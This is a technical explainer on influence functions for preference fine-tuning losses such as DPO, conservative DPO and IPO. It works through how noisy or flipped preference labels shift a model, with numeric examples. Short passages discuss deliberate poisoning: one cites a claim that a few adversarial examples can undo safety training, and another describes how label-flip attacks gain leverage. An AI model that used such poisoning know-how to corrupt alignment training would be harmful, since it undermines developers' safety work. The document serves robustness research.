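# Influence functions for fine-tuning losses: how corrupted training examples shift a model, and how redescending losses limit the shift

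## What is a corrupted training example, and what does it mean for one to shift a model?

An influence function measures how far a model's best-fitting parameters move when a small share of the data changes. Statisticians developed it in the 1960s and 1970s to find out which estimates a few bad measurements could ruin. It applies to language models because developers train them partly on large collections of human judgements, some of which are wrong. The damage a wrong judgement does depends on the loss, the formula that scores how badly the model fits each example. Some losses count a wrong judgement at full strength however implausible it looks, while under redescending losses its effect fades to zero as it becomes more implausible.

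### Fine-tuning on preference pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it learns, for example, to answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. A further stage commonly uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses, and a label recording which response a person or another AI system preferred. Researchers write y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one. The reference model is the model as it stood before this stage, and a penalty discourages the new model from moving far from it.

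To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

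where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equally good responses each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 units of reward wins about 88 percent of the time. Some upsets are therefore normal under this model, a point that matters when one tries to count errors.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the two steps. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, retrace the derivation. For the language model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting, the reward has to equal

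r(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to response y, π_ref is the same quantity for the reference model, β is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin

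g = β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)],

and the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(g). The quantity σ(g) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the winner's probability by e^10 and divided the loser's by the same factor. Such large factors are less strange than they look, because whole passages have tiny probabilities. Then g is 2, σ(g) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the judge had labelled the pair the wrong way round, the same model would have a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13, and the next training step on that pair would push the model back towards the worse response.

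### What counts as corruption

Robust statistics, the branch of the subject that deals with bad data, describes a spoiled dataset as a mixture. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, apply the idea to preference data:

training distribution = (1 − ε) × clean distribution + ε × corrupted distribution.

The contamination share ε lies between 0 and one half, because above one half the wrong labels could outnumber the right ones, and we couldn't tell from the dataset alone which were which. The parameters θ(ε) minimise the average loss on this mixture. The corrupted examples shift the model by θ(ε) − θ(0).

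Suppose a model is trained on a single pair of responses, judges prefer the first response 90 percent of the time, and the model is free to take any margin g between the two. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(g) equals the share of labels that favour the first response, so the clean optimum is g = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random, that share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent, and the optimum falls to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The wrong labels roughly halve the margin but do not reverse it. In a real model, all pairs share one set of parameters, so a shift on some pairs also affects others.

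The mixture formula doesn't specify what the corrupted examples look like, and at least four kinds of corruption need separate treatment. The simplest is random label flips. *ROPO* (2024) adopts a definition in which each label flips with probability η, regardless of the pair. Image classification also requires a version in which some classes flip more often than others. That distinction disappears for preference pairs, because swapping the order of the two responses changes the label anyway.

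Real judges make more mistakes on hard cases. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate this with a judge who picks the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference in true reward and γ sets how erratic the judge is. With γ at 1, the judge mislabels less than 5 percent of pairs with a gap of 3 and about 45 percent of pairs with a gap of 0.2. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that preference data typically has this sort of noise and that many existing remedies assume it doesn't occur. If 20 percent of all labels are wrong but the errors all fall on a quarter of the pairs, then 80 percent of that quarter's labels are wrong, and the optimum for those pairs reverses instead of shrinking.

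In a third kind of corruption, the label may be right but the text is bad. Wu and colleagues call this pointwise noise, and call a wrong ranking pairwise noise. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found a great deal of pointwise noise in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, one of the most widely used collections of human preferences. They read about 4,200 responses that crowd workers had preferred as the more harmless of two. Only 11.8 percent were acceptable, meaning that they refused or usefully explained the harm. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 43.7 percent were harmful but were preferred because the alternative was worse. A margin compares two responses, so a loss that depends only on the margin cannot account for both being bad. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses,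 the usual step before DPO, directly raises the probability of these bad answers.

Fujisawa and colleagues overstate Wu and colleagues' result when they set low-quality text aside because DPO has been proved robust to it. In their first experiment on the question, Wu and colleagues put low-quality text only into the supervised stage and left the preference pairs unchanged, and the model trained on clean text throughout still did clearly better.

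The fourth kind is deliberate corruption, in which an attacker chooses examples for their effect on the model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 10 adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training.

### How noisy preference data is

Nobody has a list of the wrong labels in a real preference dataset, so every published noise rate is an estimate. The estimation methods also measure different things.

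Researchers most often quote a noise rate of 20 to 40 percent for preference data. The range comes from Gao and colleagues, who count a preference as noisy when it disagrees with a ground truth such as an expert's judgement. They compiled it from earlier papers, and only one entry measures human annotators, with a rate of 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers on the MT-Bench questions. The other entries describe AI judges and reward models. For example, reward models disagree with 21 to 27 percent of human preferences on summaries of Reddit posts, but either the model or the human may be wrong in those cases.

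Agreement between people gives a second way to estimate how many labels are wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labellers in one project agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, even after screening, and that researchers in another project agreed with labellers 77 percent of the time. The error rate can be lower than the rate of disagreement. If two labellers err independently and equally often, an error rate of about 16 percent each is enough to produce 27 percent disagreement. Ties inflate disagreement further. In a test that *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes, trained experts and annotators from the general public judged 209 pairs and could call a pair equal. They gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent, so in most of the disagreements one side saw a difference and the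 other saw none.

Much of what is counted as noise in preference labels may belong to the clean distribution, because a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model sometimes prefers the lower-scored response, especially when the scores are close. The erratic judge of Gao and colleagues is this model when γ is 1, and they needed a γ of 1.06 to reach a noise rate of 30 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. If their reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, a judge who behaved exactly as DPO assumes would be counted as nearly 30 percent noisy on that data. People also don't always have a stable preference against which a label could be wrong. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts that the same annotator had rated.

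Fujisawa and colleagues write that over 25 percent of the feedback in Anthropic's HH data is reportedly inconsistent. They cite three other works for this figure, including the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who graded the quality of responses and did not count wrong labels. Fujisawa and colleagues' own statistical estimate is also about 25 percent. Pan and colleagues estimate 39 percent for the same data, 48 percent for SHP, another collection of human preferences, and only 6 percent for UltraFeedback, which an AI judge labelled. They used Cleanlab, software that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions. Their method probably overstates the errors in HH, because whether a response won depends on the response it was compared with, and they applied the classifier to single responses.

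*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports a lower figure. In its audit, a language model compared each of 1,490 randomly drawn records with the similar record that contradicted it most, and judged whether one of them was at fault. It faulted 14.9 percent of the 1,490. The model also makes mistakes, and the method misses errors that don't contradict a similar record. Taken together, the evidence seems to suggest that roughly 15 to 25 percent of the labels in HH are wrong, though the second digit of either number is unreliable.

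### What contaminated data does to a model

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tests this directly by fine-tuning three models on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English into French. It compares models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned after 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples were corrupted. For the reviews, corruption meant flipping the label. Accuracy on the reviews, in percent, was as follows; guessing would give 50.

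| Model | Clean | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, most reviews of every sort still have the correct label, yet Qwen2 scored close to chance. Typing errors in 40 percent of the reviews had almost no effect, and the same model scored 94.2. Scores did not always fall as corruption increased. Llama-2 did better with 30 percent of labels flipped than with none, and its question-answering score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30 percent corruption, then rose to 73.9 at 40 percent. These swings look like variation between training runs, so individual scores deserve little weight. The drop on the reviews with 40 percent of labels flipped is less likely to be such variation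 because all three models show it.

Flipped preference pairs have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on the HH data after randomly swapping winners and losers. The model's agreement with human labels on held-out pairs fell from 63.6 percent with no added flips to 61.3 percent with 20 percent of pairs flipped and 55.2 percent with 40 percent flipped. Agreement was low even without added flips, partly because the held-out labels are also noisy. Gao and colleagues, using a 770-million-parameter model, found that the harm grows faster at higher noise rates. Below a noise rate of 30 percent, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate against the model before preference training by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Random flips and flips concentrated on close pairs did about equal harm at the same noise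 rate, which suggests that for these tasks the amount of noise mattered more than which pairs were flipped.

Bad text can do far more damage than flipped labels if it follows a pattern. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 instructions with 25 to 100 percent of the answers corrupted, and tested them on 2,018 questions. When a quarter of the answers had their characters reversed, accuracy fell to almost zero and nearly every output came out reversed. When the corrupted answers were fluent replies to other questions, accuracy declined gradually from around 80 percent and reached zero only when no clean answers remained. Reversed answers share a rule that a model can learn, which mismatched answers lack. The baselines were ready-made instruction-following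 models with no further training on the clean version of the data, so some of the decline may come from the fine-tuning itself.

### The same problem in statistics

The measurements 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 have a mean and a median of 5. If someone types 700 in place of 7, the mean jumps to 143.6 and the median stays at 5. They respond differently because they minimise different losses. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so each point pulls on it in proportion to its distance, and a single point can move it arbitrarily far. The median minimises the sum of absolute distances, so every point pulls equally hard. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a compromise, a loss that is quadratic for points near the estimate and linear beyond a threshold. Under this loss, a point's pull grows with distance up to a cap and stays at that cap however far away the point is.

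Frank Hampel and John Tukey went further with the original redescending estimators. Hampel also introduced the influence function and the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. In his estimator, a point's pull rises with distance, levels off, and then declines to zero. The pull in Tukey's biweight also rises and then falls to zero, but in one smooth curve. Past the cut-off a point has no effect, so the estimate is the same as if 700 were missing from the data. These estimators reject gross errors and still make good use of moderately unusual points. However, the equation that defines the estimate may have several solutions, and a search that starts in a bad place can settle on a wrong one that ignores the good data.

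In preference data, a pair with a strongly negative margin is like an outlying measurement, because the model strongly favors the response that the label rejects. The influence function gives the rate at which the optimum θ(ε) moves as ε rises from zero. Comparing this rate across fine-tuning losses shows which ones keep the movement small when a label is badly wrong.

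## How does an influence function predict how far the model moves?

Calculating what flipped labels do to a single pair of responses was easy earlier because the optimum for one pair has a simple formula. A language model has no such formula, so the only exact way to learn what a few bad labels did to it is to retrain it without them. The influence function replaces retraining with a derivative taken at the existing model. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator viewed as functional". An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as the mean or a fitted parameter. Viewing it as a functional means treating its input as a whole distribution, which we can then alter slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method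 to modern machine learning and used it to trace a model's predictions back to individual training examples.

### The derivation

Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on one example, and let θ* stand for θ(0), the optimum on clean data. At the lowest point of a smooth function the gradient, which collects the slopes in all the parameters, is zero. The mixture of clean and corrupted data therefore satisfies

(1 − ε) E_clean[∇ℓ(θ(ε))] + ε E_corrupt[∇ℓ(θ(ε))] = 0

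for every contamination share ε. Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and E_clean and E_corrupt are averages over the clean and the corrupted examples.

The left side stays at zero as ε rises, so its derivative in ε is also zero. A change in ε has two effects on it: it shifts weight from the clean average to the corrupted one, and it moves θ(ε), which changes the gradients inside both averages. Adding the two effects at ε = 0 gives

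−E_clean[∇ℓ(θ*)] + E_corrupt[∇ℓ(θ*)] + H θ′(0) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average clean loss at θ*. The first term is zero because θ* is the clean optimum. Solving for θ′(0) gives the influence function:

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ E_corrupt[∇ℓ(θ*)].

Fujisawa and colleagues derive the same expression for DPO. (One line of their proof has a plus sign where the clean distribution should be subtracted, but the next line is correct.) Koh and Liang add weight to an example without taking any away from the rest, but they get the same formula. The clean examples' gradients average to zero at θ*, so reducing their weight slightly makes no difference to first order.

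A log-linear model with one parameter shows what each part of the influence function does. In a log-linear model, every response has fixed numerical features, and the parameters are the weights on those features. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that a language model fits this description if θ contains only the weights of its last layer. The feature difference v of a pair is the winner's features minus the loser's. With β set to 1 and the reference model at θ = 0, the margin is g = θv, and the gradient of the DPO loss is −(1 − σ(g))v. The factor 1 − σ(g) is the gradient weight, which never exceeds 1.

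Suppose that in every clean pair the two responses, A and B, differ by 1 in the single feature, and that 90 percent of labels favour A. A label for A contributes a gradient of −(1 − σ(θ)), and a label for B contributes σ(θ). Their average is

−0.9(1 − σ(θ)) + 0.1σ(θ) = σ(θ) − 0.9.

This average gradient is zero at θ* = ln 9 = 2.197, the same optimum as in the earlier single-pair example. The Hessian is its slope there, σ(θ*)(1 − σ(θ*)) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the corrupted examples are pairs whose labels always favour B, each has a gradient of 0.9 at θ*, and the influence is −0.9/0.09 = −10.

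The Hessian measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move away from the optimum. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. In the example, a share ε of reversed pairs pushes θ down with a force of 0.9ε. If θ moves by a distance d, the clean pairs push back with a force of about 0.09d, so the two forces balance at d = 10ε. The higher the curvature, the less θ has to move to restore the balance.

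### From a rate to a predicted shift

Multiplying the influence by ε gives the predicted shift. We can also compute the exact shift here, because the mixture's optimum satisfies σ(θ) = 0.9(1 − ε). At ε = 1 percent, the predicted shift is −0.100 and the exact shift is −0.096. At ε = 20 percent, the prediction is −2.0, but the exact shift is only −1.25.

The prediction overshoots because it uses the curvature at θ* throughout. As the reversed pairs move θ towards zero, the model becomes less certain and the curvature rises, from 0.09 at the start to 0.20 at 20 percent corruption. At that point, each further reversed pair moves the optimum less than half as far as the first ones did. Linear extrapolation predicts that the model starts to prefer B at 22 percent corruption, but the actual threshold is 44 percent. The formula can also underestimate the shift. If clean labels split evenly between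 A and B, the curvature starts at its maximum of 0.25 and falls as the optimum moves away from zero. At 40 percent corruption, the formula then gives −0.80, while the exact shift is −0.85.

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, also warn that, for models in general, the straight-line response may not follow the true one closely when ε is not tiny. Estimated noise rates of 15 percent or more for preference data are well outside the range where the two responses agree in the example. At those rates, the influence function is more useful for comparing losses and examples than for predicting the size of the damage.

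For one bad example among n, ε is 1/n. The predicted effect of one reversed pair among 1,000 is −10/1,000 = −0.010, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. Setting ε = −1/n estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining without it.

But a wrong label usually replaces a right one. Koh and Liang cover this case by moving weight from the original example to its corrupted version, so the gradient in the formula becomes the corrupted version's gradient minus the original's. Flipping one label from A to B changes that pair's gradient from −0.1 to 0.9, so the influence of the swap is −1/0.09 = −11.1, slightly larger in magnitude than for a reversed pair that displaces average data. The same rule applies to the mean of the five measurements listed earlier, where the loss is squared distance. Swapping 7 for 700 has an influence of 693, so the predicted shift is 693/5 = 138.6.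 This takes the mean from 5 to 143.6, which is exactly right because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere.

Few people care about θ itself. Let f(θ) be any quantity that depends smoothly on the parameters, such as the probability of a particular answer or the loss on a test example. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the gradient of f multiplied by the parameter influence:

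df/dε = ∇f(θ*) · θ′(0) = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ E_corrupt[∇ℓ(θ*)].

Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a chosen test point. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, a 2020 paper on language classifiers, uses the loss for the predicted label, so an example's score indicates whether removing it would lower or raise the model's confidence in that label.

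In the example, if f is σ(θ), the probability the model gives to A, then its slope at θ* is 0.09 and its influence is 0.09 × (−10) = −0.9. The linear prediction is that the probability falls from 90 percent to 89.1 percent at 1 percent corruption, and to 72 percent at 20 percent corruption. Both figures are exact, even though the prediction for θ at 20 percent corruption was off by more than half. The accuracy of a linear prediction therefore depends on which quantity is predicted as well as on how much of the data is corrupt.

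### When curvature vanishes

Nothing in the example depends on agreement being 90 percent. If a share p of clean labels favours A, a reversed pair has gradient p, the curvature is p(1 − p), and the influence is

−p / [p(1 − p)] = −1/(1 − p).

The table gives the pieces for four levels of agreement, along with the shift in θ when 1 percent of the data is reversed.

| Agreement p | Optimum θ* | Gradient of a reversed pair | Curvature | Influence | Predicted shift at 1% | Exact shift at 1% |
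|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.9 | 0.09 | −10 | −0.100 | −0.096 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | −100 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
| 99.9% | 6.907 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | −1,000 | −10.0 | −2.41 |

As the share of clean labels that agree with the model rises from 90 to 99.9 percent, the reversed pair's gradient grows by only a tenth, but its influence grows a hundredfold. Nearly all of that growth comes from the drop in curvature. When almost every label agrees with the model, the clean pairs' combined gradient is small and barely changes as θ moves. DPO's cap on the gradient weight therefore doesn't cap influence. The linear prediction also fails soonest where influence is greatest, because even 1 percent of reversed labels is a large disturbance when only 0.1 percent of the clean labels disagree with the model.

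The theorem of Fujisawa and colleagues gives the influence of a flipped pair only up to proportionality, as the average loss gradient, and leaves out the inverse Hessian. This is enough to tell whether a flip's influence fades as the flip becomes more implausible while the clean model stays fixed, but not to compare the damage across datasets or across losses with different Hessians. The dependence on the Hessian appears in their proof that DPO's influence stays finite. The proof gives an upper bound of 2C/L′, where C bounds the policy gradient (the gradient of a response's log-probability) and L′ is a positive lower bound on the curvature. Each dataset that meets their conditions has an upper bound, but no single bound holds for all of them. With 2C equal to 1, as in the example, the tightest bound is 11 at 90 percent agreement and 101 at 99 percent.

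The same term appears even when no labels are corrupted. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of a DPO model trained on n clean pairs with d parameters, and the bound is proportional to (1/γ)√(d/n). Here γ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function over every pair and every parameter setting they allow. If margins can reach 5, γ is at most 0.0066, and if they can reach 10, it is at most 0.000045. This bound covers the worst case, and the error will be much smaller on a dataset with many contested pairs. The cause is the same as in the table: data the model is already certain about does little to constrain the parameters.

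A large shift in θ hardly changes the model's choices on the training pair, but it does harm in comparisons that use the same parameter and where the model was less sure to begin with. At 99 percent agreement, 1 percent of reversed data lowers the probability of A on the training pair from 99.0 to 98.0 percent, and in general that probability falls at a rate of p, which is never more than 1. Now consider a test pair that does not occur in the training data and has a feature difference of 0.3. The clean model favours its better response with probability 79.9 percent, and the contaminated model with probability 76.3 percent. This drop of 3.6 points is more than three times the drop on the training pair.

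### Leverage

So far the reversed pair has had the same feature difference as the clean pairs. If its feature difference is 3 while theirs stays at 1, the model's confidence that the label is wrong rises to σ(3 × 2.197) = 0.9986, and the gradient is 3 × 0.9986 = 2.996. The influence is −2.996/0.09 = −33.3. At 1 percent corruption, the predicted shift is −0.33 and the exact shift is −0.30.

Almost all of the increase over −10 comes from the factor of 3. The gradient weight was already 0.9, so it contributes very little. Statisticians call this effect leverage. An example with unusual features moves the fit further than an ordinary example with an equally wrong label.

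Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) show in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that one part of leverage can be calculated before training. In a log-linear model, swapping the winner and the loser changes the pair's gradient from β(σ(g) − 1)v to βσ(g)v. The difference is βv for any θ, so the length of βv measures how much flipping that pair would change the total gradient. We can compute this length without knowing whether the label is right, because a flip only reverses the sign of v. In the example, flipping an ordinary pair changes the gradient by 1, and flipping the unusual pair changes it by 3.

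Their score ranks pairs by push alone and ignores the curvature from the rest of the data, which limits how far a push moves the model. With several parameters, curvature differs by direction. For DPO in a log-linear model, the Hessian is the average of β²σ(g)(1 − σ(g))vvᵀ over the clean pairs, so curvature is low in any direction in which few pairs differ. Suppose that 1 percent of the clean pairs concern medical advice and depend on a parameter of their own, again with 90 percent agreement. The curvature for that parameter is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009, and a reversed medical pair has an influence of −1,000 on it, although its feature difference is an ordinary 1. If reversed medical pairs make up 0.01 percent of the whole dataset, they move the medical parameter by about 0.1, because they are about 1 percent of the medical data.

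Koh and Liang produced a real case of this kind. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The problem was not obvious from the fitted coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. All the labels were correct, so high influence shows that the model depends heavily on an example, but more evidence is needed to tell whether the example is a mistake.

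Koh and Liang also tested leaving out parts of the formula, using a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor for how badly the model fits each training image, they overestimated the influence of many images. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, though many of them made the prediction worse.

### What the formula assumes

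The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss, a unique optimum, a positive definite Hessian (meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction), and training that has reached that optimum. Fujisawa and colleagues also assume bounded policy gradients to conclude that influence stays bounded. Each of these conditions is hard to meet in preference fine-tuning.

Even in the simplest model, the optimum is not unique. Suppose the model gives responses A and B one score each and bases its predictions on the margin, which is the difference between the scores. Adding any constant to both scores changes no prediction, so there are infinitely many optima, and the Hessian has a flat direction and no inverse. Chowdhury and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the parameters to sum to zero. They also need the data to vary in every remaining direction, a condition they call feature coverage.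 Otherwise, some parameters have no effect on any observed comparison, and more data of the same sort won't determine them.

A harder problem is that the optimum may not exist. If all the labels in the example favoured A, the DPO loss would keep falling as θ grew, without ever reaching a minimum. Preference datasets often contain each pair only once, with one label. If a model is flexible enough to fit every label, its loss has no minimum either, even if many of the labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference model, which keeps the curvature above zero, though they concede that it can still be small.

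One remedy is to add a penalty of (λ/2)(θ − θ_ref)², where θ_ref is the reference model's parameter. This raises the curvature by λ everywhere and ensures that an optimum exists. In the example with 99 percent agreement, a penalty with λ = 0.01 and θ_ref = 0 cuts the influence of a reversed pair from −100 to about −20. But it also moves the clean optimum from 4.60 to 3.14, a shift of 1.45, which is about twice the 0.70 shift that 1 percent of reversed pairs caused without the penalty. Yang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their general bounds, where the penalty divides the effect of reversed pairs by a larger number but adds a bias. When contamination is low, the penalty can therefore move the model further than the reversed pairs would have.

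The bound on policy gradients is an assumption about leverage. If no response's log-probability has a gradient longer than C, no pair can have a feature difference longer than 2C, so capping the gradient weight also caps the loss gradient. Yang and colleagues guarantee this bound in a log-linear model by scaling the features. The bound is less certain to hold in a full language model. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or word fragments), so a long response can have a larger gradient than a short one. A mislabelled pair of long answers may therefore have more leverage than a mislabelled pair of short ones, even under the same loss and at the same margin.

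Developers also rarely train to convergence. Fujisawa and colleagues, for example, train with each preference loss for three passes through the data. Away from the optimum, the clean gradient is not zero, so the term that dropped out of the derivation no longer does. Suppose that training in the 90 percent example starts at θ = 0, descends smoothly and stops at θ = 1. Evaluating the formula there gives an influence of −3.7, but reversed pairs actually change the stopping point at a rate of about −2.3. The rate for a fully trained model is −10. Stopping early reduces the effect of wrong labels, but the model also learns less from the right ones.

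Koh and Liang checked how much these violations matter by removing training examples one at a time and retraining. For a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, which satisfies the assumptions, predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They then used a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian was not positive definite. They added a damping term of 0.01 to the Hessian, which has the same effect on curvature as the quadratic penalty. Predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86. This shows that the formula ranks examples well, but not that it predicts the size of the changes accurately, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

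They found a clearer failure with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s measures how well the model fits an example. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. The Hessian therefore contains no information about how close an example is to the corner, and the formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. Replacing the corner with a very tight curve, for the influence calculation only, raised the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining to 0.95. The problem matters for preference data because SLiC, an alternative to DPO, uses a hinge loss.

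## How hard does a flipped pair pull under the usual preference losses?

A preference loss depends on the parameters only through the margin g. By the chain rule, the loss gradient of a pair is therefore

∇ℓ(θ) = −w(g) ∇g, where w(g) = −dℓ/dg.

The factor ∇g determines the pair's leverage and is the same for every loss at a given θ. The losses differ in the gradient weight w(g). To see how an implausible label affects the gradient under a given loss, we examine w(g) as g goes to minus infinity. The loss gradient is bounded if the weight stays below a fixed bound, and the loss is redescending if the weight returns to zero.

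The DPO margin has gradient ∇g = β[∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]. A training step moves θ along w(g)∇g, so a positive weight raises the probability of the recorded winner relative to the recorded loser, even when a flipped label has made the worse response the winner. The loss depends only on the ratio of these probabilities, so a step on a flipped pair can lower both if the better response's probability falls by a larger factor.

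### Three losses and their weights

Differentiating the DPO loss gives the weight 1 − σ(g) from the earlier log-linear example. The weight is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label, and it approaches 1 as g falls.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share c of the labels is wrong and trains every pair partly on the reversed label. This technique is called label smoothing. The loss is

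−(1 − c) log σ(g) − c log σ(−g).

The first term contributes (1 − c)(1 − σ(g)) to the weight and the second contributes −cσ(g). They add up to

w(g) = 1 − c − σ(g),

with a limit of 1 − c. The weight turns negative once σ(g) exceeds 1 − c, so training pulls very confident margins back to log[(1 − c)/c], or 2.20 when c is 0.1. A pair whose labels all agree therefore has a finite optimum, which it lacks under DPO.

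Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance to a fixed target. *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it as (g − 1/2)², which gives

w(g) = 1 − 2g.

This weight grows linearly and without bound as g falls. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) gives a version of the loss that uses g/β and a target of 1/(2β). This version equals (g − 1/2)²/β², and the constant 1/β² cancels in the influence function because it multiplies both the gradient and the Hessian.

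| Loss | Weight at g = 0 | at g = −2 | at g = −5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Conservative DPO, c = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| IPO | 1 | 5 | 11 | none |

The table doesn't show how often a margin of −5 occurs, so it may exaggerate how much more fragile IPO is than the other two losses. Under IPO, a pair with a margin above 1/2 has a negative weight, so training lowers the margin even when the label is correct. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) points out that the quadratic loss keeps the policy's probability ratios close to those of the reference model, and that DPO's minimiser lacks this property. If most margins are near 1/2, a flipped pair usually has a margin near −1/2 and a weight of about 2.

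The earlier one-parameter example shows how much this matters. In that example, 90 percent of clean labels favour response A and all the corrupted labels favour B.

| Loss | Clean optimum | Gradient of a reversed pair | Curvature | Influence | Predicted shift at 1%, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.09 | −10 | 4.6% |
| Conservative DPO, c = 0.1 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0.148 | −4.9 | 3.2% |
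| IPO | 0.40 | 1.80 | 2 | −0.9 | 2.3% |

IPO has the smallest relative shift, although it is the only one of the three losses with an unbounded weight. A flipped pair has half as much influence under conservative DPO as under DPO, mostly because conservative DPO's optimum lies where the curvature is higher. Under all three losses, the model starts to rank B higher when 44 percent of the data is reversed, because each loss has its optimum on the side of the majority.

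IPO is vulnerable to flipped pairs with unusual features, because a larger feature difference increases the influence through both ∇g and the weight. If a flipped pair's feature difference is 3 instead of 1, its margin under IPO is −1.2, its weight is 3.4 and its influence is −5.1, nearly six times that of an ordinary flipped pair. Under DPO, the same change multiplies the influence by 3.3.

### Flips of obvious comparisons

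Suppose the clean model gives a correctly labelled pair a margin of m. Under DPO, the correct label has a weight of 1 − σ(m) and a flipped label σ(m), so the flipped label pulls e^m times as hard. For a close comparison with m = 0.2, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. For m = 5, they are 0.007 and 0.993, so one flip cancels the pull of 148 correct copies of the pair.

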